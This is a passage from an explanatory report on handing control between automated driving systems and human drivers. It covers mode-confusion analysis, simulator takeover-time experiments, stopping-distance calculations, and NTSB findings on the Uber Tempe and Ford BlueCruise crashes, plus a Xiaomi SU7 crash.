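| Original | Nobody steers until something else alerts her | He steers, but the car unexpectedly holds its speed |
| Cancel both together | Nobody steers until she notices the car slowing | No disagreement |
| Resume steering automatically | The car steers again once she lets go | The car steers when he thinks he alone is steering |
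| Announce the change | Nobody steers until she takes in the alert | He steers, and the alert can correct his belief about speed |

Cancelling both functions and announcing the cancellation seems the best combination for these two drivers. It leaves neither with a lasting disagreement, although the unaware driver needs time to react. The model does not include the hazard to traffic behind a car that suddenly slows on a motorway.

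The form of the announcement also matters. In Sarter and Woods's simulator study, the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, and its indications vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it. The blank window in Rushby's example was the same kind of cue. A steering icon that disappears is therefore a poor warning by itself, and a driver is probably more likely to notice the chime.

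### What the search misses

An operator who understands the modes perfectly may still not be watching the display. Rushby acknowledged that his method does not account for excessive demands on an operator's attention, or for her difficulty in recalling the right mental model. He did test a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse her belief at any moment, and the search then found errors everywhere. He next added a light that was on whenever the altitude limit was armed, assumed that the pilot checked it before every action, and required her belief to be right only immediately after she acted. The search then found no errors. This proves that the light gives enough information to a pilot who checks it, but the analysis did not test whether pilots would check it.

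Rushby's relaxed check, which tests beliefs only after the operator acts, is reasonable for a pilot who gets into trouble by pressing something. But a driver can get into trouble without doing anything. If a car stopped steering because the lane markings had faded, no action by the driver would trigger the check. Analyzing a car therefore requires the stricter condition, which must hold after every event.

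Mental models also vary between people. When Sarter and Woods asked their 20 pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode, six thought pressing the approach button again would do it, and five thought they could select another mode for climbing or descending. Each wrong answer implies a different state machine. Rushby replies that the analyst is looking for flaws and does not need to reproduce any particular person's mind. If a plausible model taken from the training material leads to a dangerous state, the design deserves attention. This is a good reason to take seriously the errors a search finds, but a search that finds none shows only that the design has no such errors under the mental model it used. The table of repairs shows how easily a design can pass with one driver and fail with another.

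*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes accurately eliciting an operator's mental model as a continuing challenge. It reports a proposal by Crow and colleagues to start from questionnaires and refine the model to the smallest safe one. This model captures what operators need to know at a minimum, rather than what they believe. If even the smallest safe model has dozens of states, the designers should probably simplify the machine. Rushby also suggested checking the mental model that suits one aircraft against another, to see what pilots must relearn when they change types. Drivers change cars with much less training, and someone driving a hire car will probably rely on the mental model she has of her own car.

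Learned components are harder to describe. A neural network that finds lane markings in camera images has no short list of states, and nobody can write down in a few rules when it will lose the lane. An analyst can still include it by treating "loses the lane" as an event that might happen at any time. Rushby similarly allowed impossible sequences of events in his model, because a design that has no dangerous state under any sequence of events has none under realistic ones, although the search may raise false alarms. This approach works only if losing the lane changes the mode. If the network mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking and the car follows it, the car is in "speed and steering" and the driver believes it is "on". The two state machines still agree as the car leaves the road, so the method cannot detect a silent failure that leaves the mode unchanged.

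Later researchers added some of what the simple state machines leave out. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the exhaustive search with a simulation of pilots and automation over time. Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, replaced the driver's short list of beliefs with a model built in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. They simplified it to a finite set of states with probabilities of moving between them, so they could verify the driver model and design driver assistance on a multi-lane motorway. With an accurate driver model, researchers could in principle use such probabilities to estimate how often a dangerous state will arise, but it is hard to model rare lapses accurately.

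*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) concerns systems that combine people, software and physical machinery. It draws on research into automata learning, in which a program sends inputs to a system, records the responses and builds a state machine that reproduces them. This could help an analyst who has a finished product but no specification of its modes. The state machine may omit modes that the tests didn't trigger, such as one that a car enters only in heavy rain.

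## Simulator and test-track experiments on taking over a car

Researchers can use a state machine to prove that a driver might not know who is steering, but they need experiments to measure how many seconds she takes to regain control once she finds out. They put people in an automated car, usually a simulated one, and record what happens when the automation reaches its limit. A participant typically practises, hands over the driving and starts another task. Then a chime sounds because there is an obstacle ahead. The experimenters vary one thing between groups, such as the length of the warning, and compare how quickly and how well people respond.

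### What a takeover time measures

Eye trackers and pedal sensors record some steps of a takeover directly, but researchers cannot directly observe the moment when the driver understands the situation. The steps also overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard.

| Step | What experimenters can record | Does the published "takeover time" end here? |
|---|---|---|
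| Notice | Eyes leave the tablet or newspaper | No |
| Look up | First look at the road, hands reaching the wheel | In some studies, when the hands touch the wheel |
| Understand | Nothing direct | No |
| Choose | Nothing direct, though a mirror glance or turn signal gives a hint | No |
| Act | A button press, or the first deliberate steering or braking | In most studies |
| Stabilise | Steering and lane position settle | Rarely |

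Takeover time measured to the driver's first deliberate input includes everything up to the choice of response. But a driver who brakes in panic can have the same takeover time as one who checks her mirrors first. The German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA says drivers need between 2.8 and about 40 seconds to take over. Its *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* (2023) attributes the spread partly to differing definitions of a safe takeover.

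Response times give indirect evidence of some of the hidden steps. Liang and colleagues tabulate results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.18 seconds. Reaching for the wheel takes as long in dense traffic as in light, so drivers probably spent the extra second working out where the other cars were and whether there was a gap.

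### Five seconds of warning against seven

Seven seconds is a common time budget in these experiments. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested it early on in *Take over!* (2013), using 32 BMW employees on a motorway drive in one of the company's simulators. The car drove itself at up to 120 km/h while the drivers did a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident that blocked the right-hand lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would reach the wreck. Another group drove the same route by hand, without a warning tone.

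Drivers given 5 seconds' warning began braking after 2.06 seconds on average and steering after 2.27. With 7 seconds' warning, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. Liang and colleagues list mean takeover times of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds, counting whichever input came first. Drivers with the longer warning therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

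With more time, more drivers steered round the wreck and fewer braked. Three drivers in the 5-second group could not cope with the time pressure and made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane. The experimenters had kept the middle lane empty, but a car in the blind spot could have turned some of these successful takeovers into collisions.

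Gold and colleagues also measured each driver's strongest acceleration, combining braking and swerving. Drivers taking over from automation averaged 6.81 m/s² with 5 seconds of warning and 5.67 m/s² with 7 seconds, while those driving manually averaged 2.89 and 1.78 m/s². The difference between automated and manual driving was statistically significant at both 5 and 7 seconds, even though the analysis included only 28 drivers using automation and 13 driving manually. The difference between 5 and 7 seconds was not significant (p = 0.42), so this measure only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that drivers perform worse with a shorter warning.

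Even with 7 seconds of warning, drivers taking over after looking at a tablet manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers who had only 5 seconds. Those manual drivers acted after 1.23 seconds on average, but this figure comes from only four people, because a fifth was excluded for moving before the accident was visible.

### Why drivers with more time respond later

Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis. Drivers with longer time budgets generally took longer to respond and performed better afterwards. The analysis covered 129 studies, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). The mean takeover times it included ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

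Liang and colleagues also list figures from newer experiments by Clark and Feng, Dogan and colleagues, Huang and Pitts, Shahini and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues.

| Experiment | Time budgets tested (seconds) | Mean takeover times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Feng (2017) | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| Dogan and colleagues (2021) | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
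| Shahini and colleagues (2023) | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

The effect is small and does not appear in every study. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, five times as much warning delayed the average response by only one second. Drivers in Clark and Feng's study responded slightly sooner when they had more time.

A plausible explanation is that drivers wait until they have seen enough evidence that they must act. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, fitted a model of this kind to braking in a simulator. The main evidence is looming, the growth of an object's image as the car approaches it. The driver compares the looming she sees with the looming she expected, and the difference adds to a running total:

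change in evidence per second = k × (observed looming − expected looming) − M + random noise

Here k determines how strongly she responds to a surprise, and M is a constant fitted to the data. She brakes when the total reaches a threshold. Because of the noise, the same driver can respond at different times in identical situations.

Looming, the growth of an object's image as a driver approaches it, is slow at a distance. At 32 metres per second, the image of a stationary car 1.8 metres wide grows by about 0.15 degrees per second at 150 metres. At 50 metres it grows nine times as fast, by about 1.3 degrees per second. A driver who gets an early warning therefore looks up at a hazard that still seems remote, and her evidence that she needs to react builds slowly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites a review that judged models based on this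 build-up of evidence the most promising account of takeovers, partly because drivers respond to a takeover much as they respond to an emergency when driving by hand.

If this is right, a driver's takeover time is not fixed. A mean of 2.1 seconds from an experiment with a 5-second budget measures how quickly people responded under that pressure, not how long they would need to respond well.

### Takeovers without time pressure

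Many handoffs are not emergencies, as when a car approaches the exit where its automation ends. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied such handoffs with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and resumed control when the car prompted them, with no hazard to avoid.

Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at a simulated 70 mph, Claims Journal reported. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. The typical driver was much closer to the fast end of the range. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that median response times were only 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver was doing.

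The slowest time is a poor guide to how quickly that driver could have taken over in an emergency, because she had no reason to hurry and could finish her paragraph first. But the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so every driver knew another was due. A driver who has gone an hour without a request might take longer still.

Eriksson and Stanton warned against using takeover times from emergency experiments to design routine handoffs. With only 7 seconds of notice before a planned handoff, a driver may swerve or brake harshly when nothing on the road requires it. Stanton argued in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should accommodate the full range of response times, rather than the mean or median. Some researchers now propose adapting the time budget to each driver.

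### Control after the takeover

A driver who has taken over may still drive badly. Researchers call how well the driver does "takeover quality." Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature but no generally accepted criterion. One common indicator is the minimum time to collision, which is the closest the car came to hitting the obstacle, measured as the time left before impact at its current speed. A driver can keep this number high by braking abruptly, so the same takeover may look safe on this measure and rough on another.

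Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, examined how long drivers in a simulator took to regain steady control. The automation switched off at regular intervals for some drivers, and for others after they had looked away from the road for a certain time. Both groups took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, though drivers who could predict the switch steered more steadily. Wandering a little within the lane for half a minute is not necessarily dangerous, but in an emergency the driver has to make the hardest manoeuvre at the start of that period.

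Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, tested whether the control drivers use to take over makes a difference. Thirty Norwegian drivers rode in a simulated car at 110 km/h, with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. On each run, they could switch off the automation with only one control: the pedals, the steering wheel or a button. On the last run, the car rounded a curve towards two crashed vehicles and gave a takeover request 5 seconds before it would reach them. Ten drivers had each control.

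| Control | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Slowest driver (seconds) | Mean minimum time to collision (seconds) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.04 | 1.74 | 3.07 | 0 |
| Steering wheel | 2.00 | 2.69 | 1.81 | 1 |
| Button | 2.49 | 6.64 | 1.35 | 3 |

All but one of the drivers took over within 5 seconds, yet four crashed, so at least three crashed after taking over in time by the usual definition. The button seems especially bad because a driver who presses it still has to brake or steer, whereas a driver who takes over with the brake pedal has already begun to avoid the crash.

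With ten drivers per control, the crash counts are too small to rank the controls reliably, but the differences in takeover time are large. These differences also make experiments harder to compare, because two laboratories using different controls could report takeover times more than a second apart even if their drivers were equally alert.

### When no warning comes

The experiments described so far all gave drivers of automated cars a takeover request. According to DEKRA, most research concerns takeovers with a warning, but takeovers without one apparently make up the vast majority in real traffic.

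McDonald and colleagues tested responses to silent failures with 64 people aged 19 to 65, none of whom had driven an automated car before. Their simulated car had Level 2 automation and travelled at 65 mph in a line of three vehicles, one second behind the vehicle ahead. After five miles, either the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stalled car, or the lead vehicle braked. Half the participants got a takeover request and half got none. Each participant drove four times, facing an urgent and a less urgent version of each event.

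In every condition, the median takeover time was longer after a silent failure, but the effect was not statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues note that similar studies had found a significant effect. They had told their own participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive, and they describe the result as a "best case scenario" for silent failures. They had also told participants that the car would ask for help at its limits, which was untrue for half of them. Real drivers may form the same false belief by reading the manual carelessly.

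Eleven of the 256 drives ended in a crash, eight of them in the stalled-car scenario. The researchers excluded these drives before comparing takeover times. That makes sense if they wanted to model how drivers regain control, but it removes the drivers who coped worst. If silent failures caused most of the crashes, the exclusion would hide part of the effect the experiment was meant to detect.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for about 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to intervene. Twenty-one drivers hit the object while looking at it. Some may have judged that the bag was safe to drive over, but Victor and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a mismatch of expectations,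 in which drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

These drivers had completed the first two steps of a takeover but failed at the third. Under the evidence model, this could happen because a driver who trusts the automation expects the car to approach the obstacle for a while before braking, so the early looming does not surprise her. She becomes surprised only when the car fails to slow as expected, and by then she may have too little distance left.

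McDonald and colleagues describe a related model by Seppelt and Lee, who drew on Degani and Heymann's comparison of machine and user models. The model predicts that a driver will respond to a takeover request immediately if her idea of the system matches its actual state, and will otherwise fall back on what she can see, such as how fast the gap is closing. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, the driver therefore did not notice the handoff at first, and it was late by the time she did.

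### Stopping distance and the slowest drivers

A second or two can decide whether a car stops. Consider a car travelling at 72.4 mph, or 32.4 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle, the kind of hazard involved in the Ford crashes that the next section examines. Braking at a constant 7 m/s², the car needs this distance to stop:

32.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 75 metres

Suppose that a warning sounds when the hazard is 120 metres away. The driver can use 45 metres before she must brake, and the car covers them in about 1.4 seconds. If she needs 2.7 seconds, close to the average in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, the car travels 87 metres before she brakes and has 33 metres left. Its speed at impact is then:

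√(32.4² − 2 × 7 × 33) ≈ 24 metres per second, or about 54 mph

The car still has more than half its original kinetic energy, because that energy depends on the square of the speed.

The calculation assumes a dry road, a car that holds its speed until the driver acts, and a driver who brakes without swerving. The last assumption is fairly realistic. McDonald and colleagues examined 286 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a study of ordinary driving, and in 249 of them the driver only braked. Keeping everything else the same and varying the driver's response time gives these results:

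| Time before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.0 seconds | Stops about 13 metres short |
| 1.4 seconds | Stops just at the hazard |
| 2.0 seconds | Hits it at about 37 mph |
| 2.7 seconds | Hits it at about 54 mph |
| 3.5 seconds | Hits it at about 69 mph |
| 3.7 seconds or more | Hits it at full speed |

The average time drivers need to respond can be within the limit even when some of them would crash. Imagine ten drivers who get this warning. Eight need 0.9 seconds and two need 3.0 seconds, so the mean is 1.3 seconds, just within the limit. A designer who looked only at the mean would conclude that the warning was long enough. Eight drivers would stop with room to spare, but the other two would hit the stationary vehicle at about 60 mph.

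At 110 km/h with a 5-second warning, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking within about 2.8 seconds to stop in time. In Karimi and colleagues' experiment, the drivers with the button took over after 2.49 seconds on average, but three of the ten crashed. A designer therefore needs to know the response time that 95 or 99 per cent of drivers can meet. Small experiments estimate this poorly, because the slowest 5 per cent of a group of 13 is less than one person.

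The example also assumes, too generously, that the driver gets full braking as soon as she touches the pedal. In the braking model that McDonald and colleagues fitted to their urgent scenarios, deceleration began at 0.4 m/s² and rose by 4.25 m/s² each second, reaching its maximum of 7.4 m/s² after about 1.6 seconds. With this braking pattern, the car needs about 95 metres to stop instead of 75, even though its maximum braking is slightly harder. If the warning comes at 120 metres, the driver must respond within 0.8 seconds to stop in time. If she takes 2.7 seconds, she hits the hazard at about 66 mph, which is 12 mph faster than if full braking were immediate. To stop in time with that 2.7-second response, she would have needed the warning at about 182 metres.

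Published takeover times usually end when the brake pedal passes 10 per cent of its travel, so they leave out most of the build-up to full braking. An engineer who subtracts a takeover time from a time budget and assumes full braking for the rest will overestimate how many drivers can stop.

### How well the results apply to real roads

The lack of danger in a simulator could lengthen or shorten takeover times. Some participants may make less effort because a crash can't hurt them, and others may try harder than usual because a researcher is watching. The shorter average in manufacturers' road records suggests that people respond faster in real cars. But Liang and colleagues report that the four manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. That range is wider than the gap between the road records as a whole and the published studies, so it would be rash to correct simulator results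 by a fixed amount.

Participants also expect to have to take over. They have usually practised a takeover shortly beforehand, and most would guess that the experiment includes one. In a review of 83 takeover experiments, McDonald and colleagues found that people responded faster and crashed less after repeated exposure to takeovers. In their own experiment, participants met an event on every drive, after less than five minutes at 65 mph. By the fourth drive, even those who never received a warning had good reason to watch the road. Gold and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one emergency, but they learned less from each person as a result.

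Short drives probably make people look more capable, too. Fourteen minutes with a tablet can take a driver's eyes off the road, but it can't reproduce a year of commuting in which the car never needed help. If the laboratory findings on overreliance carry over to cars, that year should make drivers monitor less. The half-hour test-track drives came somewhat closer to that experience and produced many crashes, although the real car, the silent failure and the choice of obstacle may also have contributed. McDonald and colleagues' review found too little evidence to judge how fatigue, trust, age or the level of automation affected takeovers.

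The participants are not typical drivers either. The automated group in Gold and colleagues' study had an average age of 27.6 and worked for a car manufacturer. Karimi and colleagues chose people aged 23 to 38 because they thought this group was more likely to adopt the technology. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover time between older and younger drivers, but another team found that older drivers took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones.

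Excluding some drivers can raise or lower a study's average. Gold and colleagues left out four drivers because the accident had caught their attention and changed how they reacted, so the results describe distracted drivers, as intended. McDonald and colleagues left out drives that ended in crashes, so their takeover times describe drivers who avoided crashing. An engineer who compared the two averages directly would be comparing drivers selected in different ways.

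## Investigations of road crashes

Crash investigators study drivers who expected an ordinary trip, unlike participants in a driving experiment, who expect something to happen. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates serious accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Its investigators build a timeline, which in recent crashes can be accurate to a fifth of a second, and the agency then names a "probable cause". Probable causes are less certain than timelines because they also depend on what would have happened if the driver had acted differently.

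### A test car that waited before braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
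|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as "other" and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system returns to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system returns to "bicycle", recognises the danger and suppresses braking for one second |
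| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, some of them standing still.

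Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. But the alert sounded only after the second had passed, so Uber's design relied on the operator to act during that second without telling her she needed to. This made it an unnoticed handoff, and then a late one when the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

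The changing classifications contributed more to the crash than the suppression of braking did. When the system detected the danger, the car was about 23 metres from the woman and travelling at roughly 43 mph. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that point would still have left the car hitting her at about 16 mph at best. The system had first classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. If it had braked then, the car could have stopped in under 30 metres.

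The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors later charged the operator.

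### Ford's rule for stationary vehicles

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. In both, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered.

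BlueCruise controls speed with adaptive cruise control, which slows the car behind slower traffic. Ford designed this function to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The rule therefore applies to a broken-down car that is already stopped in the lane when the sensors first detect it, but not to a car that brakes to a halt while they are tracking it.

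Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. Sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge support for a stopped car. At higher speeds the system has to identify obstacles from further away, where such mistakes are more likely, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Uber suppressed braking for much the same reason. Both companies reduced false alarms by relying on a person to respond to some real hazards.

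The Ford also had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond adequately. Ford rates confidence in a detection from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5 from the camera and radar together. Ford said it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at night and at motorway speed. The Mach-E had done well in safety organisations' tests, but their fastest test with a stopped car ahead was at about 50 mph.

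Above 65 mph, the driver was effectively the only reliable protection against a stationary car, yet BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. A driver could not have learned this from the owner's manual. It warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph threshold and describes emergency braking as working up to the car's maximum speed. The dashboard has different icons for hands-free and hands-on driving, but the NTSB describes none for the threshold. Formal analysis can find this kind of design flaw, in which the car has two states that require different things of the driver but apparently look the same to her.

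Drivers can exceed the threshold without speeding. The speed limit was 70 mph in San Antonio, where the earlier of the two crashes happened.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10. He was following directions to a charging station, shown on the centre dashboard screen. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The Ford's driver-facing camera recorded where he looked during the last five seconds before the crash, and data sent to Ford included records of two earlier alerts.

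| Seconds before impact | What the driver did | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Received an alert for looking away | 970 metres |
| 12 | Could have seen the Honda from this point on | 400 metres |
| 8 | Received another alert for looking away | 270 metres |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Looked at the screen | 170 metres |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Looked at the road | 120 metres |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Looked at the screen | 110 metres |
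| 1.6 to 1.2 | Looked at the road | 53 metres |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Looked at the screen | 40 metres |
| 0.2 to 0 | Looked at the road | 7 metres |

The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

By the time he looked at the road for the second of these glances, it was too late to stop. At 74.7 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 80 metres to stop, so he had to be braking fully 2.4 seconds before the impact. If the braking built up gradually, as in the model that McDonald and colleagues fitted, he had to start about 3 seconds before the impact. He looked up at 3.6 seconds, which left him only 0.6 seconds to react. He might still have swerved, but his best chance to avoid the crash came earlier, in the seven seconds after the Honda came into view.

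The alert 8 seconds before impact came within that period, and he presumably looked up in response. The NTSB considered the growth of the Honda's image the main cue that the car was not moving. But the Honda was 270 metres away, and its image was growing by only about 0.05 degrees per second, a third of the rate at 150 metres. A driver who looked up briefly could have seen a car ahead without realising that it had stopped. The system had also not detected the Honda when it issued the alert, which was only an instruction to watch the road and gave him no reason to look for a stopped car.

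Ford's monitoring system issued an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road 4 per cent of the time. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. During the last five seconds, the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. Under the criteria of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, a driver counts as distracted after looking away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

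The driver's brief glances were probably too short to reveal a hazard he did not expect. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched short clips of driving scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could detect it from less than half a second of footage. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, they missed 57 per cent of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A stationary car on a quiet motorway at night is much closer to the second situation.

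The car failed silently, so the handoff of braking to the driver went unnoticed. The car kept steering and holding its speed, and nothing indicated that it would not stop for the Honda. The data cannot confirm that the driver was relying on the car to brake; he may have believed that the road was clear.

What the car detected is also unclear. The module that should have recorded its view of the road stored nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but police video showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash. Data from another module show that emergency braking was switched on but that the system never requested it. Investigators therefore cannot tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence for the system to act.

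### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius.

This time the module recorded the last two seconds. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle about 71 metres ahead and off to the right. This vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. For the next second or so, the system registered no vehicle. It registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, at 15 metres, and gave the detection a confidence of 0. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds,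 but investigators could not establish whether the driver received it.

These figures suggest that the 65 mph rule did not change the outcome in Philadelphia. Even without the rule, cruise control could not have braked for the Elantra until the system registered it, 15 metres away. Full braking from that point would have reduced the impact speed only from about 72 to 64 mph. A useful repair would have had to improve the detection of stationary cars as well as remove the rule.

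The monitoring system recorded, with high confidence, that the driver had watched the road throughout the five seconds before impact. Its camera's only picture, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her forearms against the steering wheel and the edge of a dark, rectangular object in her left hand. Investigators suspected the object was a phone, so they put another person in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held on top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. The camera sits on the steering column, facing the driver, so it cannot capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

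The Philadelphia crash involved both an unnoticed handoff and a late one. The car did not alert the driver that it had failed to detect the Elantra, and any warning she received came too late to act on. But the NTSB also blames her condition and her speed. It estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A later blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have impaired her further.

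Speeding reduced the time the driver had to respond. The curve gave drivers a clear view of the Elantra's position from about 160 metres. The car needs 75 metres to stop when braking hard from 72 mph, which left her at most 2.6 seconds to respond. At 45 mph it needs 29 metres, so she would have had about 6.5 seconds. An average driver in the takeover experiments needs roughly 2.7 seconds, so even a sober, attentive driver would have had difficulty stopping in time at 72 mph, but might have swerved.

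Drivers could use BlueCruise without the function that keeps the car's cruising speed near the speed limit. The NTSB inferred from the Ford's speed that this function was off. Even if it had been on, the driver could have set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph in this work zone. The agency named Ford's poor integration of the function as a contributing factor.

The finding that this driver had "adequate opportunity" to avoid the crash is less well supported than the same finding about San Antonio. The Genesis may have blocked her view until shortly before the crash, and the NTSB acknowledges that two seconds of data is too little to show when the Genesis changed lanes. The NTSB's argument depends partly on her being able to see the Genesis swerve, and on how much time she would have had at 45 mph. The argument is convincing evidence that her speeding was a cause, but weaker evidence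 that an attentive driver travelling at 72 mph would have stopped in time.

### A warning followed by a quick takeover

The driver of a Xiaomi SU7 apparently took over within a second or so of a warning and still hit a concrete barrier. The crash killed three people on an expressway near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, on the night of 29 March 2025. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road and diverted traffic to the other side. Three days after the crash, Xiaomi published a log of the car's last minutes.

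According to Xiaomi, the driver was using the company's navigation-assisted driving system at 116 km/h, and the car had warned her to hold the wheel about eight minutes before the crash. At 22:44:24 the system warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. At 22:44:25 the driver took over, turned the wheel to the left and pressed the brake pedal 31 per cent of the way. The car hit a barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm was 97 km/h.

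This crash looks like a simple case of a late handoff. The driver would have been among the fast responders in a simulator study. At 116 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 74 metres to stop, so full braking has to begin about 2.3 seconds before the car would reach the barrier. No driver could have stopped in time if the warning came two seconds before impact, while a warning at four seconds would have left up to 1.7 seconds to respond.

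The published times are not precise enough to show which it was. Because Xiaomi gave them only in whole seconds, the gap between warning and impact could have been anywhere from about one second to nearly five. The takeover could have come almost immediately after the warning or nearly two seconds later. The log also doesn't show when a person could first have seen the barrier or whether the signs before the roadworks were clear.

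All of these timings come from Xiaomi, which had an interest in showing that its system gave a warning and that the driver was in control when the car crashed. Even if both are true, they don't explain much, because a driver who receives control a few seconds before hitting a barrier is formally in charge but has very little choice about what happens next. For this reason, a US reporting rule covers serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

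### An override that the car obeyed

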